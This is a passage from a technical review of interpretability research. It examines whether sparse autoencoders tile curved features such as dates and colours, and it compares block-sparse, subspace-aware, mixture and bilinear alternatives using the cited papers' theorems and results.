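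They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, given the right sparsity and sufficiently varied data. A larger dictionary should then keep these atoms and add rarer ones. This contradicts the usual view that SAE features keep splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two text-embedding models, from Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron families. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared activation patterns instead of directions, 59.7% and 66.4% of features had a match. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for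 principal components.

These results are good evidence that many features are stable, but the test on directions can't rule out curves. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If a small dictionary tiled a circle with eight directions and a larger one tiled it with sixteen, every direction in the small dictionary would have a match in the larger one. Activation patterns are a harder test, because a direction that covers a narrower arc is active less often. Even so, the unmatched 30–40% could include many curved features.

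Peng and colleagues also ran all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", through the largest Gemini SAE and kept only the activations of twelve month-related features. PCA on these twelve numbers, which ignores the features' directions, reproduced the loop in the original embeddings. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. They conclude that correlated activations alone can produce a manifold, even if the features' directions are unrelated. They chose the features and filtered the colours after inspecting the data, so the experiments show that this explanation is possible but don't measure how often it holds.

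The demonstration also fits the other reading. If twelve atoms have directions u₁, …, u₁₂ and date z activates them with strengths f₁(z), …, f₁₂(z), their sum is u₁f₁(z) + … + u₁₂f₁₂(z), which is Modell's formula for a curve. An SAE that tiled a true curve would produce similar activations. Both sides can therefore agree that the dates form a loop, and they disagree over whether the twelve atoms are separate units. The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle this either. If an activation could hold only one date at a time, the atoms for January and July would never occur together, and the theorem's conditions would fail.

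### Which observations would separate the two readings?

If features tile a curve, neighbouring directions should become more parallel as the dictionary grows, because the tiling gets finer. Peng and colleagues instead expect related directions to become less similar as mixed features separate into atoms. For features that detect words starting with "a" followed by various second letters, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072. The same measurement for dates and colours would be more informative, since those are the disputed cases.

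Neighbouring character-count features overlap even in a dictionary of 10 million features, which suggests that they lie on a curve. However, Peng and colleagues attribute correlated directions in other large SAEs from Anthropic to an overly strong sparsity penalty. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar count features in dictionaries of different sizes, which is easier to explain with stable atoms than with a tiling that can shift or subdivide freely. Training SAEs on the same activations at several sparsity levels would help distinguish these explanations.

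The reconstruction error should also differ. If the dates consist of a few atoms, the error should fall to the noise level once the dictionary contains them all. If they lie on a curve that keeps bending out of the flat pieces between neighbouring directions, the error should shrink gradually as directions are added and be largest at points between them.

Interventions could test whether the pieces act separately. On a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday. Since Mistral's answer followed the angle, that midpoint should produce the answer for Tuesday, whereas separate atoms should produce a mixture of the answers for Monday and Wednesday. But Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the plane with an average, which would also have erased most of any separate weekday atoms, so mixing the complete activations for Monday and Wednesday would be a fairer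 test.

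## What does a fixed dictionary do to a curved feature?

A feature that varies along a curve can point in infinitely many directions, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains only finitely many. How well the dictionary covers the curve depends mostly on how many of its directions can be active at once.

### Covering a circle

On the plain circle of radius 1, with one active direction per input, a point at an angle φ from that direction has an error of sin φ even with the best weight. To keep the worst error at 1%, every point has to be within 0.01 radians of some direction. If weights can be negative, each direction covers 0.02 radians around itself and another 0.02 on the opposite side of the circle, so the whole circle takes about 157 directions. Most SAEs allow only non-negative weights, which doubles the number to about 314.

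The problem disappears with two active directions, because any two directions that aren't parallel span the plane if their weights can be negative. If the weights must be non-negative, a dictionary of three directions 120° apart is enough, because every point lies between two of them.

But an ℓ1 penalty also increases with total weight, which keeps falling as the directions get closer together. If n directions are evenly spaced at an angle δ = 2π/n, and the two nearest ones reproduce each point exactly, the average total weight around the circle is tan(δ/2)/(δ/2).

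| Non-negative directions | Worst error with one active | Average total weight with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 38% | 1.055 |
| 24 | 13% | 1.006 |
| 314 | 1% | 1.00003 |

Doubling the number of directions from 4 to 8 reduces the weight by 17%. Beyond 24, all additional directions together reduce it by less than 0.6%. This fits the circle experiments by Michaud and colleagues, in which the loss levelled off after a few dozen directions.

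### Features with more dimensions

For features that span more than a plane, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound. Suppose the feature's vectors have length t and span d dimensions, at most k directions may be active, and the worst-case error is ε. If k is less than d, the number of directions N satisfies

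N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C doesn't depend on ε. Once k reaches d, the exponent is zero, and d directions reproduce every vector exactly.

The proof compares areas on the sphere of possible feature vectors. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the part of the sphere within ε of that subspace has area at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kN^k ways to choose the active directions. The regions near these subspaces must together cover a patch of fixed area, which gives the bound.

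Approximating an ordinary sphere in three dimensions to within 1% error, with one active direction at a time, requires at least 20,000 signed directions. This lower bound grows as the inverse square of the error. With two active directions, it grows as the inverse square root, so making the error 100 times smaller raises the bound tenfold.

The proof assumes that the feature fills some patch of the sphere in its d-dimensional subspace. An arc in a plane meets this condition, but a curve in three or more dimensions doesn't, because it has no area. Features with a single changing value, such as a date or a temperature, trace out only a curve. Covering a curve of length L takes about L/(2ε) directions, spaced about 2ε apart, however many dimensions the curve spans. If two neighbouring directions can be active at once, the error on a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the spacing, so the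 number of directions needed grows only like 1/√ε.

The difference is large for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose curve spans about six dimensions. With one active direction and an error of 10%, the bound for a filled patch would be 100,000 times the constant C. But the curve has only 150 counts, so 150 directions are enough to reproduce all the averages exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi illustrate their argument with a helix, which they treat as three-dimensional even though a single number locates a point on it.

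Shi and colleagues add that a finite dictionary can represent a curved feature to any desired accuracy, though curvature increases the number of directions it needs. The bound matters only if fewer than d directions are active for the feature. Many SAEs activate 64 or more directions per input, so they could use six for one curve. If they tile the curve anyway, the reason must lie in training.

### Why ℓ1 training leaves the basis

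Dalili and Mahdavi found such a reason in the ℓ1 penalty. Let the columns of D be the directions in the dictionary. For each input x, they take the code c with the smallest loss,

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁,

and average this loss over vectors spread uniformly on the feature's sphere.

Suppose the dictionary contains a perpendicular basis v₁, …, v_d of the feature's subspace. The penalty then shrinks each coordinate of x by λ. If every coordinate is larger than λ in absolute value, the residual is

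r = λ(±v₁ ± … ± v_d),

with the signs of the coordinates. At the optimum, no atom in the dictionary may have a correlation with r above λ. The basis directions meet this limit exactly. But the diagonal direction (±v₁ ± … ± v_d)/√d has a correlation of λ√d, so r/λ isn't a dual certificate for a dictionary that includes the diagonal. Adding the diagonal therefore lowers the loss.

On the circle with λ = 0.1, the loss for a point at 45° is 0.131 with the two basis directions and 0.095 with a single direction at 45°. The same effect appeared in the first section, where ℓ1 minimization selected the diagonal atom for (1, 1).

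The instability theorem applies this to a dictionary with a basis and at least one spare direction. Rotating the spare direction towards the diagonal leaves the loss unchanged at first, then lowers it, so the basis is not a minimum if λ is small compared with t.

The theorem covers one feature in isolation, so using spare directions carries no penalty. It also assumes the best possible code for every input, which a trained encoder may not produce. It does not show that training would follow this path, since the first part is flat and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

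Dalili and Mahdavi then argue, more briefly, that the process continues until the dictionary has about (t/λ)^(d−1) directions. On the circle, however, the process has no such stopping point. Adding a direction halfway between two neighbours lowers the loss at any spacing, but by less as the spacing shrinks, as the table shows.

Real dictionaries are much less redundant. The same paper grouped similar directions in two standard SAEs and divided the size of each group by the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for an SAE trained on Mistral 7B and 2.18 for one trained on GPT-2. Even a large group of perpendicular directions would have a ratio of about 1.25.

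A group of directions for one feature doesn't prove that the feature is curved. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two directions.

### Do curves crowd out other features?

In a full SAE, every direction that covers one feature is unavailable for another. Michaud and colleagues model training as a division of N directions among features. They assume that each direction serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features,

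p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N,

where p_i is how often feature i occurs and L(n_i) is the loss on it when it has n_i directions.

If every feature is a single fixed direction, the best division gives one direction to each of the N most common features. A curve or surface can use more than one. Suppose the loss on each feature falls like n^(−β), and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls like i^(−(1+α)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

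- If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common features absorb most of the new directions.

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, with β well below α = 0.5. A dictionary of 100 million directions found 3 million features and used the other 97 million directions on that manifold.

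Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single artificial features to see which values of β are realistic. When all the points had length 1, the loss on high-dimensional spheres kept falling as the SAEs used more directions, up to at least 10,000. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, β was only about 0.05. But when the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d directions, one for each end of each axis. This happened with both ReLU SAEs, which use an ℓ1 penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set any output below a learned threshold to zero.

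This result looks inconsistent with the instability theorem, because a finer cover allows a code with lower loss at every length. The encoder may explain the difference. Suppose a direction should be active only for points within 30° of it. For points of length 1, the encoder can do this by applying a fixed threshold of 0.87 to the inner product. At length 2, the same threshold activates the direction for points up to 64° away, and at length 0.5 the direction never activates. Tiles that work for one length therefore fail for others.

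TopK SAEs avoid this problem. They keep the k largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero, so if the encoder has no offsets, scaling the input doesn't change which directions are active. They could therefore more easily tile a feature whose length varies, as the lengths of real features do. For example, the weekday circle in GPT-2 is closer to a cone.

Michaud and colleagues did not determine whether curves crowd out other features in practice. To estimate α, they sorted the directions in two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models by how often they were active, and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They concluded that α might be 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these measurements would give a negative α and favour the harmless case. Tiling would also distort the estimate, since it splits one common feature into several rarer directions.

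A second check was for directions almost parallel to their nearest neighbour. In the Gemma SAEs, at most about 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE examined further, those neighbours never activated across more than 250 million tokens. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of nearly parallel directions, though some may be duplicates. The Gemma results are evidence against very fine tiling but not against coarse tiling, since even with 24 directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of about 0.966, just below the threshold.

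### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways directions can represent a curve or surface that spans d dimensions. In capture, a fixed group of at most d directions reproduces every point. In shattering, each direction is active only in its own small region, so different points activate almost entirely different directions. In dilution, several directions are active at each point, the active group changes gradually along the curve, and the total number of directions is much larger than d. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

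The paper includes a theorem about when capture occurs. Suppose that some d directions in the dictionary span exactly the feature's subspace and the coherence of the whole dictionary is below 1/(2d − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the feature with a small error, an idealized decoder captures it with an error of the same order. The bound on coherence is the classical condition from the first section. It requires correlations below 0.33 for a circle and below 0.09 for a curve that spans six dimensions, so a dictionary that tiles a curve finely cannot satisfy it.

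Shi and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a spanning set that does not appear in the paper's own measurements. They also point out that its idealized decoder uses matching pursuit instead of the trained encoder. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary would allow rather than what training produces.

To study training under controlled conditions, the researchers created 48 artificial manifolds, with six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each manifold lay in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and all had the same average size. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with almost no noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active.

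Capture was measured by keeping the n directions that explained most of a manifold's variance, discarding the rest of the code, and checking how much of the manifold's contribution the remaining code reproduced. If d directions are enough, the SAE has captured the manifold. The score was highest with about four active directions. It fell with fewer because unrelated manifolds shared directions, and with many more because redundant directions were active at every point.

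Even the best setting can't have captured every manifold, because it uses only four active directions and, by my count, four of these manifolds together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average.

 

The definition of capture is also too strict for non-negative codes. With non-negative coefficients, two directions reach only the points between them, so they can't reproduce a circle centred at zero. The solutions Michaud and colleagues found used about 2d directions. All 48 manifolds together span at most 126 dimensions, so 2d directions for each would have fitted into the dictionary of 512.

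Replacing the dictionary's directions with points doesn't solve the problem. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of stored points. If an activation contains both a weekday and a month, every stored point must represent a particular combination, such as a Tuesday in March. Covering all combinations takes 84 points, whereas separate directions for 7 days and 12 months take 19. The paper proves more generally that these points can't lie close to the individual manifolds.

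### Dilution in a language model

The main experiments used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 dimensions. The activations came from prompts about concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year, for example "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Moving an activation step by step between the average activations for different values of a concept smoothly changed the probabilities of related words, such as "cold" and "warm", so the model's output depends on these regions of activation space.

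They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times as wide as the activations. Three were standard ℓ1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. The other two were BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active directions over a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Most of the SAEs had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active directions.

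None of this produced compact capture. As the researchers allowed more directions, the explained variance kept rising and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold spans. They classify this as dilution. Averaging over manifolds and SAE types could hide individual cases of capture. Real activations also don't allow a concept's own contribution to be isolated exactly, so some of the extra directions may describe other differences between the prompts.

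Dalili and Mahdavi present their instability theorem as the explanation for this dilution. But the theorem analyses the ℓ1 penalty, which only the standard SAEs among the five types use. For the TopK types, a more likely reason is that using fewer active directions on one feature leaves more for the others.

The activations of individual directions resemble the tuning curves of neurons in the brain, each of which responds most strongly to a certain range of values. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company behind the study, reports that on the temperature curve, a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. On the weekday circle, different directions respond most strongly to different days.

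The pattern for years is more complicated. Most of the SAEs learned some directions for the decade and others for the last digit. Each last-digit direction is active once every ten years, so it doesn't cover a single interval on a timeline. It could cover a strip along a helix that makes one turn per decade, or the decade and the digit could be two separate features.

Tiling complicates both interpreting and editing single directions. On a unit circle, adding one unit of the 90° direction to the point at 0° gives a point at 45° with length 1.41, which is off the circle and only halfway to the intended 90°. Tilings are also not unique, because rotating all the directions together covers the circle equally well. Consistent with this, the directions in different SAEs matched only weakly, but the SAEs' activations on points from the same manifold matched strongly.

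### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is spread over many directions, one has to find out which directions belong to it. Similarity isn't enough, because directions that capture a subspace can be perpendicular, and tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The alternative in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which looks at joint activity, relies on the Ising model that physicists developed for magnets. Let s_i be 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

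exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i ).

h_i accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling J_ij describes how directions i and j depend on each other after the model accounts for all the other directions. Capture should give positive couplings, because the whole group activates together. Shattering should give negative couplings, because one tile's activity excludes the others. Dilution should give a mixture. The method groups directions with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group's activations have a low-dimensional shape.

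The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. But conditional probability, the chance that one direction is active given that another is, did about as well as Ising couplings and is much simpler to compute. Nine directions are too few to show how the measures would perform on a full dictionary.

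They then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one that tracks how uncertain scientific text is. These examples show that the method can generate hypotheses, but not how often the groups it finds are real.

Shi and colleagues point out that a coupling of zero means two directions are conditionally independent only if every pattern of activity has a positive probability. A TopK SAE violates this condition because it always activates exactly k directions. With k = 64, for instance, if 63 of the directions outside a given pair are active, exactly one of the pair must be active, even if the two are unrelated. This problem applies directly to the experiments on artificial data, where all the SAEs were TopK. It is weaker for the BatchTopK SAE, because the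 number of active directions can vary between inputs.

The researchers call regrouping a workaround. Many directions respond to more than one concept, which makes the couplings less clear, and a poor tiling limits how well any grouping can work. Goodfire also doubts that processing directions after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

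## Do dictionaries of subspaces recover curved features better?

Regrouping the directions of a trained SAE repairs a split that training has already made. A block-sparse dictionary tries to avoid the split by using small subspaces as its units. It models an activation as

x = D₁z₁ + … + D_G z_G + noise.

Each D_g contains b perpendicular unit vectors, and z_g holds the b coordinates of a point in the subspace they span. Only a few of the blocks z_g are nonzero. If a curve lies in one of these subspaces, a single active block can represent any point on it. This is a compromise between a finite list of atoms and a continuous dictionary, because the method requires the number of dimensions the curve spans but not its shape.

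### Counting blocks instead of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive the penalty from a prior in which each feature is absent (z_g = 0) with probability 1 − π. Otherwise z_g is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R and volume V. They assume Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The most probable code minimizes the negative logarithm of the posterior probability. The noise contributes ‖x − D₁z₁ − … − D_G z_G‖²/(2σ²). An absent block contributes −log(1 − π), and a present one contributes −log(π/V) wherever it lies in the ball. Activating a block therefore always adds log((1 − π)V/π). Multiplying everything by σ² gives the problem

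minimize ½‖x − D₁z₁ − … − D_G z_G‖² + λ · (number of active blocks),

with λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π). The position inside an active block costs nothing.

Larger blocks cost more to activate because V grows with b. For example, if π = 1% and R = 10 in units where σ = 1, λ is 7.6 for b = 1, 10.3 for b = 2 and 12.9 for b = 3. (These values depend on the choice of unit, because the derivation compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density.)

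The prior matches a feature that fills a subspace better than one that lies on a curve. For a feature on a circle, nearly all the points that the prior allows in the circle's plane would never occur, because a circle has no area. Fel and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis about activations and also assume that each feature spans few dimensions.

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general. The convex substitute replaces the count with ‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖, the block norm that appeared earlier as the atomic norm of a dictionary of subspaces. With this penalty and a single block, the best code comes from the block soft-threshold, which shortens a vector z by θ without turning it:

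z → max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0) · z.

With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which points in the same direction. The block (0.6, 0.3) is shorter than 1, so it becomes zero. The ordinary soft-threshold for the ℓ1 norm shrinks each coordinate separately and would turn (3, 4) into (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction.

The block norm removes the incentive for tiling that Dalili and Mahdavi found in the ℓ1 penalty. In the earlier unit circle example, adding a direction at 45° reduced the loss there from 0.131 to 0.095. With the block norm, a block that spans the plane has a loss of 0.095 at every angle, so adding the direction doesn't reduce the loss.

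### Three versions and a test with known answers

Fel and colleagues built three block-sparse featurizers. All of them compute the code in one pass and rebuild the activation linearly, but they select the blocks differently:

- The vanilla version has a free linear encoder and decoder, and keeps the k blocks with the greatest length.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder times one learned number.
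- The group lasso version applies the block soft-threshold, with a learned θ for each block, and adds the block norm to the training loss.

None of them uses the ReLU of a standard SAE, which sets negative outputs to zero and would confine each block to part of its subspace.

In a controlled test, the researchers placed 128 artificial features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and half were circles, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Their subspaces had about 237 dimensions in total, so they had to overlap. Each data point was a noiseless sum of four points, each from a different feature. For every feature, they picked the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the variance of the feature's contribution that block reproduced.

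The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Least squares with the true active subspaces, which are unknown in practice, scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it was allowed as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature had dimensions.

These scores show that blocks can separate overlapping curved features when the data follow the model. But blocks had two advantages in this test. The score measures how much of a feature fits into one compact unit, so an SAE that rebuilt the sum well with many directions would still score poorly. The researchers also reported the best configuration of each method. For the vanilla version, the best configuration had four active blocks of four dimensions each, which suits data with four active features of at most three dimensions.

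### How many dimensions do real features use?

The true features in real activations are unknown, and choosing the block size b by reconstruction error doesn't work because the error keeps falling as b grows. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total covers which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

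Specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying individual directions. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same total number of directions has to select 48 of 12,288, which takes about 449 bits.

The researchers trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. They allowed a loss of 20% of the variance, which barely affected image classification and segmentation, although depth estimation required more accuracy. The Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits when its blocks had two to four dimensions, and it needed fewer bits than an SAE for every number of blocks and every sparsity level tested.

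However, these comparisons hold the number of blocks fixed as b grows, so a dictionary with b = 3 has three times as many directions and active coefficients as the SAE. Both need the same amount of information to identify the active units, so the advantage must come from a smaller error. The best block size for the vanilla version was between one and three, and b = 1 is an SAE. Fel and colleagues trust only the direction of the effect, because the minima are shallow.

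They also measured how many dimensions each block uses with the stable rank, which is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and b if the variance is spread evenly. Even with 16 dimensions available, the average stable rank settled between two and four, and they conclude that DINOv3 features are on average roughly three-dimensional. But the effective rank, which gives more weight to directions with little variance, was about 10 of 16 for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions and about 3 for the group lasso. A typical block has a few dominant directions, but it may also have weaker ones that matter.

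Blocks also detected single ImageNet classes better than SAE directions did, but the test favored blocks because the researchers fitted the best readout direction inside each block for each class, while a single SAE direction leaves nothing to fit. Their lighting experiment is more direct. They rendered twelve objects while moving the sun, then searched for blocks that varied with the light. The length of one block's code followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the cast shadows. Both were active for all twelve objects, so they don't depend on one shape.

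### One block for the orientation of a curve

InceptionV1, an older image model, has neurons that detect curves. Each responds to a narrow range of orientations, and earlier work with SAEs found more curve detectors in the gaps between those ranges. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block that is active at every orientation and reproduces the whole family of detectors.

They gave this block 16 dimensions and fed the model synthetic curves at angles from 0° to 360°. The block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they split into harmonics, as in the earlier circles with added coordinates. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic repeats every 180°, which would explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

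Any closed curve has a Fourier series, so the researchers checked whether noise could have produced the higher harmonics. They kept the input's first harmonic, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held about 0.04% each. In the original activations, these harmonics held 26% and 17%, so if anything the block understates them.

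Block size matters for this curve because its three harmonics span six dimensions, while most of the DINOv3 experiments used blocks of size b = 3. If each harmonic's variance is spread evenly over its plane, a three-dimensional block could hold only about 68% of the recovered curve's variance, and other blocks would have to supply the rest.

### A subspace-aware autoencoder

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a similar model for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E_k for each block k, keeps the s blocks with the longest results, and multiplies these by decoder matrices D_k. Training minimizes

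Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖_* + … + ‖D_K E_K‖_*),

where the first sum runs over the training activations. The product D_kE_k maps an activation to the block's contribution, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The penalty lets a block switch off dimensions that it doesn't need.

Their recovery theorem applies to one feature in isolation, whose vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. If only one block may be active, blocks have at least d dimensions, and λ < t²/d, then every global minimum of the average loss uses a single block whose decoder spans exactly the feature's subspace. The solution is unique except for the choice of block and a rotation inside it.

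The reason is that splitting a feature means paying the penalty several times. If a block receives average energy μ in some direction, the cheapest way to handle that direction costs

- μ if μ ≤ λ/2, and
- λ − λ²/(4μ) if μ > λ/2.

Once the energy exceeds λ/2, this loss grows more and more slowly, so the total is lower when one block has all the energy than when two blocks share it. On a unit circle with λ = 0.1, a single block receives energy 0.5 in each of two directions, and the total loss is 0.19. If one block handles the left and right quarters of the circle and a second handles the top and bottom quarters, the total is 0.33.

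The theorem does not guarantee that different features end up in different blocks. If two features lie in perpendicular subspaces and never occur together, one sufficiently large block gives exactly the same objective value as two separate blocks.

When several features are active at once, Dalili and Mahdavi rely on a classical condition for block recovery. With ten active blocks, it requires unit vectors from different blocks to have correlations below 1/19 (about 0.053). Their GPT-2 dictionary can't meet this condition if every block uses all six of its dimensions. A counting argument shows that with 2,048 such blocks in a 768-dimensional space, some pair must have a correlation of at least 0.086.

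They also argue that SASA needs fewer training activations. To learn a feature to within an error ε, their bound for SASA grows like 1/ε², while the bound for an SAE with one active direction grows roughly like 1/ε^(d−1). The advantage is therefore clear only for features with more than about three dimensions. For a circle and an error of 10%, their formula gives about 500,000 activations for SASA, while the lower bound for the SAE is under 100.

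### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with existing SAEs trained on twice as many tokens. They measured absorption, in which a specific direction takes over part of a general one. For example, a direction for words that begin with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a direction for lions already includes that information. The prediction score in the table measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

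| Measure | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral 7B, SAE | Mistral 7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active coefficients | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Prediction score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

Compared with the SAEs, SASA greatly reduced absorption on GPT-2 but reconstructed slightly less well. On Mistral it did better on every measure with far fewer active coefficients. The SAEs came from other projects, so the results reflect other differences in training as well as architecture.

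A second comparison on GPT-2 used the same data and token budget for all methods. Mean absorption was 0.046 for SASA and 0.114 for a TopK SAE, the best of the five baselines. Automatic interpretability scores were almost the same for SASA (0.833), TopK (0.831) and BatchTopK (0.840). SASA explained the least variance of all the methods, leaving 1.1% unexplained compared with 0.7% for the two TopK types. The reduction in absorption is the best evidence for SASA, but absorption concerns first letters, which are not obviously curved features.

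The evidence on curved features is weaker. One GPT-2 block of six directions responds to days, months, seasons and years, for which Engels and colleagues had found 35 SAE directions in three separate groups. The block is more compact, but it combines several features in one unit, which the recovery theorem allows. Six dimensions may also be too few. It took 14 to explain 90% of the variance in the raw activations for a set of prompts about time, although some of that variance probably came from the wording of the prompts.

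Dalili and Mahdavi's plot of the block also shows the months in a circle. They made it by fitting a linear map that sent the twelve monthly averages as close as possible to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates and only twelve points, such a fit would explain about half the variance of the targets even for random data. The plot shows that calendar order can be read from the block, but not that the months form a circle there.

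### Choosing a region instead of adding features

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also use subspaces, but they don't add them up. Their mixture of factor analyzers treats activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own centre μ_k and a few directions of variation W_k. It generates an activation by choosing one region k and setting

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

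To decompose an activation, the method computes the probability that each region produced it. These probabilities sum to 1 and serve as weights for the regions' reconstructions.

The researchers trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Broader concepts often spanned several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three. So a mixture can also tile a concept, using flat patches instead of single directions.

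As with the dictionary of points in the previous section, weighted averages can't represent sums. If one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but every weighted average lies on the line segment between them. A mixture would need a separate region for each combination of features, and the artificial test by Fel and colleagues has 10,668,000 possible combinations of four features out of 128.

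The mixture scored 0.38 in that test. Fel and colleagues then kept its learned subspaces but changed the decoding. They selected the few subspaces that best fitted each data point and combined them by least squares, sometimes with brief additional training. This raised the score to 0.88, so the mixture had learned useful subspaces even though its own decoding couldn't add them. They call this method a heuristic because it abandons the assumption that each point comes from one region.

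Mixtures can still be useful for locating and changing information. On a test of which components carry a city's continent in Gemma, Shafran and colleagues report 85.7% for the mixture and 71.7% for SAEs. On a multiple-choice task in Llama, the mixture scored 70.5%, SAEs 65.6% and plain PCA 74.3%. They fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's training data and took the other scores from published results, so the SAEs may not have had the same advantage. In steering experiments, moving an activation towards a region's centre usually worked better than adding an SAE direction, but prompting the model worked better than either.

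SMixAE (Francel, 2026) is closer to a block-sparse dictionary. As Fel and colleagues describe it, SMixAE sends the activation through a set of small "experts", each with a few output coordinates, and keeps the experts with the longest outputs. It scored 0.71 in their test. They attribute the shortfall partly to a rectifier in the encoder, which treats positive and negative values differently. Removing the rectifier and selecting experts separately for each data point, instead of over a whole batch, raised the score to 0.85. Fel and colleagues also proposed the block-sparse featurizers, designed this test and made both changes to SMixAE, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

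### Quadratic features

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe shapes with equations instead of listing directions. Each unit of their bilinear autoencoder computes the product of two linear readouts,

f_j(x) = ⟨l_j, x⟩ · ⟨r_j, x⟩.

Sums of such products can describe curved surfaces. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ⟨u, x⟩² + ⟨v, x⟩² is constant on a circle in their plane. The squared length of a Grassmannian block's code is the same kind of sum. Because the units are polynomials, one can study their combinations from the weights alone. Dooms and Gauderis used this to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new".

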